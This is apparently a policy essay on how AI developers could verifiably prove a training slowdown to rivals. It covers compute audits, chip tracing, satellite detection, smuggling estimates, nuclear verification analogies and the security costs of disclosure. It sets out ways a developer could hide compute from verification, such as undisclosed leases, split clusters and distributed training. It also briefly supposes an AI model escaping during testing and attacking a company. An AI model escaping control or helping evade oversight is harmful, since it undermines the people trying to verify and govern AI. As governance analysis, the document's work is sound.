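A government would put its own reputation at stake by sending a message to another government. The United States and China have the beginnings of a channel, though for a different purpose. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and said that moving from opacity to transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important, as the Associated Press reported in *Bessent* (2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing didn't initially say whether it would accept, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

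China accepted within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which both promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to work on crisis communications between their militaries.

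The AI channel is for warnings about serious incidents. If another model escaped during testing and attacked a company in China, the U.S. government could use it to say quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Neither government has said that the channel will carry news of training runs, slowdowns or compute totals. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

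The dialogue that accompanies the channel may be a better place to discuss slowdowns. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary didn't list that topic. At their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

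The two governments could agree to add a short regular message to the dialogue, listing the training runs above an agreed size that developers had reported. Beijing would have some reason to believe Washington's list, because Washington would lose credibility in later talks if Beijing caught it lying. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group in which each side would share how it uses testing and restrictions to pace development. The group would start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, where Chinese officials could ask questions. The working group seems a better place for claims about slowdowns than the incident channel, because a disputed claim about a training run could make officials slower to believe an urgent warning from the same source.

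A developer can't send such a message itself. It can offer its records to officials and ask them to pass on the figures, but an administration that opposes slowing down may decline.

### What happened to the plutonium declarations

States have made regular voluntary declarations of this kind about plutonium. In 1997, nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States, agreed on guidelines for managing the plutonium in their civil nuclear programs. Each country tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) every year how much separated plutonium it holds, and the agency publishes the figures. The guidelines don't cover military stocks. They are not a treaty, and a country that stops reporting faces no penalty.

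The IAEA publishes the declarations it receives without certifying them, although its inspectors separately check civil material in countries without nuclear weapons. Countries round large holdings to the nearest 100 kilograms, which can hide up to 50 kilograms, while the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The declarations still show whether a stock of many tonnes is growing. A published compute total rounded to one significant figure could similarly show whether a developer's largest runs are growing.

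Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In 2014 it emerged that Japan's two most recent reports had left out about 640 kilograms of plutonium in fuel loaded into an idle reactor. Japanese officials said they had thought such fuel was exempt. Outside experts could not have questioned the figure if Japan had declared it confidentially. Developers would face similar disputes over what to count, such as whether a total should include reinforcement learning.

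China's last declaration, for the end of 2016, reported 40.9 kilograms of separated civil plutonium. It then stopped reporting while it built fast reactors, which can produce more plutonium, and larger plants to extract plutonium from spent fuel. American officials and independent analysts began to ask whether China wanted some of this plutonium for warheads. The missing reports attracted attention because China had been reporting every year, but they didn't prove that it wanted the plutonium for weapons, since a government can have many reasons for secrecy.

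A developer could make a missed report equally noticeable by promising to publish a list of its large training runs on the first day of every quarter. A rival would then learn something from a missed report, even if it couldn't verify the published ones. But China reported its plutonium while it had very little and stopped as it prepared to make much more. A developer might likewise publish faithfully through a slowdown and stop just before it sped up again. Its rivals would then know that something had changed, but not what.

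## How can a developer show that it has no undeclared compute?

A developer can't prove that it has no undeclared compute. It can only lower the limit on how much might exist until a rival stops worrying about it. Audits, network taps, inspections and government notices all start from the clusters that the developer has declared. A rival could accept every figure about those clusters and still suspect that a training run is happening elsewhere.

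Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. After that, inspectors would see only the compute that developers chose to show them.

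### Where the compute could be

A developer could hide compute by leaving a data center it owns off its list. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, an undisclosed lease would be quicker. Besides the giant cloud companies, there are at least dozens of "neoclouds", newer firms that mostly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity. A developer could rent from one of these firms through a subsidiary or a reseller to keep its own name off the contract.

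A developer inside a larger company may not need a lease to get undeclared compute. Google uses AI chips for search, advertising and cloud customers as well as for its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and outsiders don't know how it divides them. Epoch AI therefore gives a wide range for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025, from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Its range for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which owned most of its chips, is narrower, from 551,000 to 700,000.

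A partner could also train the model on its own machines and hand it over to the developer. The partner might be another company or a government, since national laboratories own large clusters too. Or the developer could link many sites, each too small to attract attention.

### How much missing compute is too much?

Dean and Larsen think a demanding audit could limit the error in a developer's reported compute shares to about 6%. Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents, about as many as Meta's main AI lab had at the end of 2025, and an auditor can account for all but 6% of them. The other 60,000 chips might be broken, idle or still in their boxes. But if they were training a model at 40% utilization, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 49 days. According to Anthropic, most of its 2026 models used no more compute than that. The same chips would need about 16 months for a run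 as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

If the auditor could account for all but 0.5% of the chips, the missing 5,000 would need about 19 months to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. By then the model would probably be well behind its competitors.

Audits have to become more precise as fleets grow, because a rival cares about the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. To leave no more than 5,000 of them unaccounted for, an auditor could have been off by at most 1.3% in 2024 and 0.3% in 2025.

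Nuclear inspectors face this problem too. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% leaves 80 kilograms unaccounted for, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's rule of 8 kilograms each. Even with excellent instruments, a small error matters at a plant that large.

Better algorithms also reduce the amount of undeclared compute that rivals can tolerate. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, 2,500 hidden chips can do what 5,000 did before. A developer whose fleet quadrupled while its methods became twice as efficient would need an audit eight times as precise to reassure its rivals as much as before.

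### Following chips from the factory

AI chips are easier to trace than most goods because few companies make and buy them. Epoch AI combines chipmakers' financial reports with press coverage and analysts' estimates to work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, without naming companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

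Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, since it is about 17 times the gap in the example.

Even when a chip is traced to an owner, someone else may be using it. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so a chip listed under Amazon could be running any customer's work. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

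Chips also spend time in transit. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom ships 60,000 H100-equivalents in less than three days. An auditor would need delivery and installation dates for each batch to distinguish ordinary delays from diversion.

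Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip were tracked from the factory to its data center, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. The old chips' share of the world's computing power would also shrink over time. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two. But 60,000 hidden chips could still train the same model in the same 49 days.

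Tracking can continue after installation. A chip can answer signals from several servers whose positions are known, and the delays show roughly where it is. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometers from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to AI development, describes this method in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work. Like signed chip reports, the method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key. Otherwise it can show that a listed chip has stayed where it should be, but it can't find an unlisted chip.

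### Contracts and payments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that cloud companies already collect data on their customers for billing and performance monitoring. If these records showed that a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks, that would be evidence of a large training run. However, the records give only an upper limit on the run's size, and a customer could evade the check by splitting its work among several providers.

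The Joint Research Centre suggests a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for this data to show that they have complied with the rules. A developer that wanted to prove restraint could do the same. Each provider would sign a statement of the chip-hours it had sold to the developer and its affiliates, and the auditor would compare the total with the developer's job records.

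Those statements would still miss a provider that the developer hadn't named, so the developer could also ask companies it doesn't rent from to confirm that they had sold it no compute. Even if the five largest owners all signed, 29% of the world's AI compute, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, would be uncovered, so the developer would need dozens of neoclouds to sign as well. The signatures would be weak evidence unless the companies knew who was behind each large account. Banks already have to find this out about their customers to prevent money laundering, and the Joint Research Centre describes a similar duty for cloud companies.

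Accountants are more likely to notice if a developer buys undeclared chips than if it rents them. In two smuggling cases from Epoch AI's research, H100s sold for about $25,000 each. At that price, 60,000 of them would cost $1.5 billion, which a company with audited accounts would find hard to hide. Renting them for 49 days would cost at most about $210 million, which the developer could book as ordinary cloud spending.

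### Lessons from smuggled chips

American export controls provide the best real test of how many chips go missing despite efforts to track them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

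Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had gone missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each was likely to handle. The median results were about 530,000 and 700,000.

Earlier estimates used less data and were somewhat lower, but the ranges overlap. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 159,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

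Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling is detected. Its central value is 25%, chosen partly by comparison with tax evasion, and its range is 10% to 80%. Because this share is assumed, a rival can't use the estimate to judge how likely investigators are to find hidden chips. But the estimate does show that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear even when a determined government, a chipmaker and several newspapers are all looking.

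Investigators have had the most success when they could compare two independent records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it counted the company's equipment. Epoch AI puts the gap at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the gap in the example. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 chips went to China. Comparing two countries' customs data can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

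An American developer has little reason to buy smuggled chips, since it can buy them legally. Estimates of chip smuggling matter more if a Chinese developer claims restraint. Any smuggled chips it used would be missing from official sales records. Declaring them could expose its suppliers, so even a sincere developer might leave them out.

### What satellites and power meters can find

The largest data centers are impossible to hide. Epoch AI has used news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images to map 96 AI sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The site with the most power capacity, at 1,037 megawatts, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and is owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most compute, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia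 has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. So when nobody is hiding a site, outsiders can measure one with not much more compute than the missing 60,000 H100-equivalents, even in China.

In November 2025, the sites Epoch AI had mapped held an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The other 85% wasn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI had concentrated on the largest sites and many local governments don't publish full construction records.

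Smaller sites are harder to pick out, mainly because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an observer would see at several sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out if nobody hides it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | Usually |
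| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | No |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one small study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than outside researchers.

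A single cluster of 60,000 H100s would draw about 83 megawatts by Epoch AI's power formula, so the building would probably be identifiable in satellite images. A cluster of 5,000 would draw about 7 megawatts and might well go undetected. Satellite images are still fairly useful to a developer trying to prove restraint, because a single cluster small enough to go undetected would take more than a year to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

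More efficient chips will erode this advantage. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10-megawatt site with equally modern chips could hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, a year later a site with the same power could hold about 19,000.

Finding a building also doesn't show what it is for. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chip factory can produce the same load. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and most of them have nothing to do with frontier AI. An observer would need evidence from leases, deliveries or an insider to link one of these buildings to a particular developer.

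### How likely is a hidden site to be found?

Published studies describe which sites could be found, but they don't give reliable odds of finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. A government could power such a site without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

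*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden underwater data center could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. The project would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and other ships can track the ships that lay the power cables. The site would be much harder to find after that, though maintenance visits might reveal it.

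Intelligence agencies can look for the people and money behind a secret project instead of the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests watching financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. It also proposes sting operations, in which an agent poses as the head of a secret project to see which chip owners will rent to them. An agency could do this without the developer's help, but it would rarely publish what it found, so other rivals would learn little.

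Insiders may be the best chance of discovering a secret compute lease, because it looks like ordinary business to outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that people working on a secret project may be worried about the danger themselves. A government could pay them to come forward, though this might look like bribing citizens to betray their country. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple enough to start now, but say the programs' success depends on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A few executives could arrange a lease through a reseller, but running a large training job on the leased compute would take more people, unless AI agents did most of the work.

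### Many small sites instead of one

A developer could split the missing 60,000 chips into twelve clusters of 5,000, each of which could be too small for satellites to detect reliably. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centers gives cheats a reason to spread a training run across many smaller ones. Whether splitting the run works depends on how much the sites need to communicate.

Ordinary training needs constant data exchange over very fast links, but the DiLoCo method lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, described a version that also compresses each exchanged number to 4 bits. Models of up to 4 billion parameters trained this way scored roughly the same as normally trained ones.

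At 4 bits per parameter, one exchange for a trillion-parameter model is 500 gigabytes. An ordinary commercial link of 10 gigabits a second could carry that in about seven minutes, which would be tolerable if the sites exchanged results every few hours. But a trillion parameters is 250 times the size of the largest model in those tests, so the findings may not hold at that size. We also can't infer from a 2025 experiment what developers can do privately at the end of 2026.

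Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because each site can run its own copy of the model on tasks independently and send back mostly text. The developer could keep a small cluster for updating the model and spread the rest of the compute across other sites.

More sites also create more chances to get caught. If investigators had a 5% chance of finding each of twelve sites, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With a 30% chance for each site, it would be almost 99%. The sites would need separate leases, deliveries and technicians, and one discovery could lead investigators to the others. Splitting a run therefore helps hide it from satellites but probably makes leaks more likely. Koopmanschap and Barten also worry that training over slow links could eventually use consumer graphics chips, which chip accounting doesn't cover.

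### What nuclear inspectors missed

The IAEA faced the same problem for decades. Under the standard agreement it introduced in the early 1970s, a country had to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors then measured the declared stocks, compared them with the operators' books and sealed the storerooms. They did this well, but governments that wanted a bomb could build what they needed at undeclared sites, where inspectors had little routine access.

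Inspections can miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and reported nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment program with thousands of staff. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors hadn't visited.

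Checks on declared material can point to something undeclared, as they did after North Korea's first nuclear declaration in 1992. The government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Chemical tests suggested that it had separated several batches, and American satellite images showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the two sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was false, but they never established how much plutonium was undeclared.

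In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and requires countries to report nuclear-related activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can also sample dust and surfaces, where traces of enriched uranium can survive for years. The protocol had an early success in 2004, when South Korea disclosed small, secret enrichment experiments done in 2000 while preparing its first declaration under the new rules.

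But each country decides whether to accept the protocol. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had never declared. Neither Iran nor Syria had the protocol in force at the time.

A developer could copy the wider nuclear declarations by reporting its chip orders, leases and power contracts along with its clusters. Chips that have trained a model carry no trace of it once someone wipes their memory, so an auditor has no equivalent of the dust samples that nuclear inspectors take. The auditor has to rely on records that other people kept at the time, much as the IAEA used old operating records to check South Africa's account of its uranium.

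### Why a company has less room to hide than a state

A company can't order its chip suppliers, cloud providers or electricity utility to falsify their books, or stop aircraft from flying over its data centers. A government can do much of this on its own territory, and it can also build a data center on a military base, classify the site and prosecute anyone who reveals it.

Some companies that hold a developer's records are also its competitors. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, can therefore see some of the compute its rivals use. A false statement by either customer about that capacity would be risky, because SpaceX would gain from exposing it. Amazon and Google have less reason to expose Anthropic, since both have invested in it.

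Separate sources of evidence can make up for one another's weaknesses. In the earlier Bayes example, a rival that started with a 30% belief in the slowdown reached only 39% after a clean report, because the auditor had only a 40% chance of catching a hidden cluster. Suppose cloud providers' statements, power records and a whistleblower program each have that same 40% chance. If they fail independently, at least one would expose the cluster about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and the rival's belief after a clean report would rise to 64%. But a provider that was helping the developer could falsify both its lease records and its power readings, which would make the combined checks less likely to expose the cluster.

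These advantages mostly disappear if a foreign rival thinks the developer's own government is helping it. The government could lend the developer a cluster from a national laboratory or a military program, and the company's suppliers would have nothing to report. The search would also be harder in the United States than in China. According to Epoch AI's customs research, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 60,000 hidden chips would be about 3% of China's share and 0.4% of America's.

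## What does each disclosure cost in security, competition and law?

Most of the evidence that would convince a rival would also help a thief, a saboteur or a competitor. A compute total doesn't help a thief, but it persuades few people. Job logs and inspections are more convincing, but they also expose more information. A developer acting alone accepts that exposure even though nobody has promised to slow down in return.

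### Why states refuse to let others watch

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when arms races leave both sides poorer. A state can remove the other side's fear of secret cheating by allowing inspections, but it often refuses because the other side would also learn how to attack or outbuild it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Under a deal, the watcher rewards the first state for not arming, and withdraws the reward if it learns of a violation. A cheat loses the reward if the new weapons succeed, since everyone then knows about them, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it. The chance of losing the reward is therefore

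λ + τ(1 − λ),

where λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a failed one. With λ at 10% and τ at 50%, it is 55%. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, the deal holds only if this chance multiplied by the value of the reward is at least the expected gain from arming, minus its cost.

That sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, above which the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose the watcher needs a 70% chance of detecting a violation. If the other state can safely allow monitoring that gives up to an 80% chance, they can agree on any level from 70% to 80%. If anything above 50% exposes too much, they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

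Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the 2003 war. A developer that turns inspectors away may likewise be keeping its promise and refusing inspection to protect something else.

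The tradeoff between transparency and security is worse when an activity is easy to disguise and when checking it would expose other secrets. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, because training looks much like inference from outside, and the machines that outsiders could inspect to confirm restraint also hold the model weights and research code. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this tradeoff the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

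In the model, a state that might arm never opens up without a deal because it would get nothing in return, which suggests that a lone developer has little reason to disclose. A developer may still gain customers, recruits or a rival's goodwill, but none of these is guaranteed. It can stop disclosing if the rival doesn't respond, but it can't take back what it has already revealed. Anything it publishes is also available to every competitor and criminal, as well as the government it hopes to reassure.

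### What a thief or saboteur could use

The greatest danger is theft of a model's weights, because the thief can then run the model without paying to train it. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for protecting weights. At level 1 a developer can probably stop amateurs, and at level 2 professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND considered attackers ranging from one person with $1,000 and a few days to 1,000 experts with $1 billion and several years.

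By this scale, the same disclosure can be harmless at one developer and serious at another. If a developer is at level 3, a leading state can probably steal its weights already, so a map of its network would save that state some time. The map could do more harm if it reached a criminal gang that would otherwise have failed. A developer trying to reach level 5 has to assume that its most capable enemies will use every detail. RAND thought that getting there would require help from national security agencies.

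A data center's address is of little use for stealing weights, though a spy could use it to find technicians to approach. A network layout is more useful because it shows which machines hold the weights and which links leave the building. Traffic volumes could also help a thief judge how much copying would go unnoticed. If a site normally sends out 10 terabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte, trillion-parameter model over 100 days would add only 0.2% to the traffic.

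Workload logs contain the most information, including which job is training the next model, who launched it, and when it saves checkpoints. A thief could use them to choose which employee to target, and a saboteur could time an attack for the week when it would do the most damage. The developer can avoid handing over the logs by hashing them or by repeating a sample of jobs on a secured computer. But attackers could also get in through the monitoring equipment, so Baker and colleagues want specialists to vet network taps and sensors extensively and limit what these devices can do.

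Inspectors can memorize a layout, leave a device behind or befriend a disgruntled engineer. A developer can escort them and take their phones, but the more it controls what they see, the less a suspicious rival will learn from the visit.

Reporting to a government creates another copy of the information to protect. In 2020, American officials discovered that hackers working for Russia had used network software made by SolarWinds to break into several federal agencies. One was the Commerce Department, which would later have collected training reports under President Biden's order. A foreign agency could use a planned start date and FLOP total to decide when to try to steal a model, though neither would help it carry out the theft.

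### What outsiders and insiders reached in 2026

In October, a startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded the company months earlier. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models.

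Cathedral didn't reach the weights, the code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said the startup had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to commercial programs that Anthropic used for sales and administration. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report and thought that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

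The intrusion suggests that the information transparency measures would collect is easier to steal than model weights. Anthropic seems to have guarded its weights much better than its office software, and a plan to postpone a training run is more likely to be in meeting notes and Slack than stored with the weights. Sharing that information with an auditor would also put it on another company's computers.

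Security failures at suppliers have already exposed Anthropic once. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorized use of the restricted model to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's breach followed one at LiteLLM, a software supplier, and the LiteLLM breach allegedly resulted from fake security credentials provided by another company, Delve. An auditor holding records from several developers would be a more valuable target than any of these firms.

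On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested one of its engineers, who is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint says the engineer had no authority to use the room but had been near it about six times in September. The engineer had also used an office tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

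If the allegations are true, someone with an ordinary job and some calendar entries could try to record the company's leaders. An evaluator with employee-like access has similar opportunities, and a foreign inspector might also have a government's help. But the case also suggests that letting evaluators in adds less risk than it seems to, because a large developer already trusts thousands of employees. Six more people add little risk if the developer has screened them, but they add more if a hostile government chooses them.

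Thieves also target information other than model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes an indictment that accused a Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centers, which a detailed inspection might also cover.

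### Do known data centers become targets?

The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarizes a seminar by Vaynman, notes that information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal targets and military capabilities. In 1955, Soviet leaders objected to American proposals for aerial inspection partly for this reason.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with cyberattacks and if necessary bombing data centers. They thought this threat could keep the peace by discouraging such bids, and advised building data centers far from cities. If they are right, a developer might reassure a rival by disclosing where its clusters are, because the rival could then stop a sudden dash for dominance. The developer's neighbors and cloud providers would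 probably be less comfortable with that disclosure.

Smaller attackers need only an address to target a person or building. Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026) reports that in April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. OpenAI said the man had also made threats outside its headquarters.

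The usual reply is that large sites are visible anyway. Epoch AI has already mapped many of them from public sources, so publishing their coordinates would give a foreign air force nothing new. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman found that limits on building the largest warships succeeded between the world wars because spies could check compliance without inspectors.

This reply works well for the locations of large sites, but it doesn't cover details such as which hall holds the weights, where the power and network cables enter, and when the guards change shifts. Nor does it apply to clusters under about 10 megawatts or to rented halls in shared buildings, which satellites can't reliably identify. A developer could publish its large sites and give an auditor the rest. It could also publish a hash of the full list, so that it couldn't quietly change the list before a later inspection. It should add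 random text to the list before hashing it, since otherwise an attacker could test likely lists until one matched.

After an attack, a developer that copies its checkpoints to another site every hour would lose at most an hour of training, but it might wait a year or more for new electrical transformers. So the power equipment may need more protection than the date of the run.

### What competitors could learn

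A competitor could learn a good deal about a developer's finances from its compute shares. Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents and uses 19% of them to serve customers. At $2 an hour, those 190,000 chips would cost about $3.3 billion a year. If the developer's annual sales were $10 billion, a competitor considering a price war could work out that the developer could halve its prices and still cover the cost of serving customers.

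Fortnightly reports could also reveal release dates. The research share would jump when a big run began and fall when it ended. The share for customers might rise just before a launch, as the developer prepared for demand. After a few models, a competitor could estimate how long each stage takes and schedule its own launch a week before the developer's.

Publishing the total compute used to train a model can help a competitor's researchers. Suppose two developers release equally good models, and one reports using 10²⁶ FLOP. The other used four times as much, so it learns that a much more efficient method exists. It still doesn't know the method, but it has more reason to look for it and can stop buying more chips in the meantime. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report.

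Anthropic has already disclosed its spending on compute in its stock market filing, and will presumably disclose more in quarterly reports. A company that is still private would lose more by publishing the same figures.

Rounding the figures would hide a lot and barely reduce their credibility. If Dean and Larsen are right that even a demanding audit could be wrong by about 6%, a report of exactly 20% for capabilities research is more precise than the evidence behind it. An auditor could instead confirm that the share stayed below 30%. A rival would still know that the developer wasn't using 66%, but a competitor would find it much harder to calculate margins or notice the start of a training run. Long delays are less attractive because a report three months late, though it would reveal little about the next launch, wouldn't help a rival decide whether to hold back its own training this month.

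### Could proof of a slowdown help a rival speed up?

Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. In that case, a developer that proved its restraint would only alert its rival to a good time to speed up.

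Many of the people involved claim to have different preferences. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that means this would rather slow down together than win a race, and game theorists call its situation an assurance game. The difference decides whether disclosure is worth anything, as some invented payoffs for the rival show:

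| Outcome for the rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Rival races, developer slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Rival slows, developer races | 1 | 1 |

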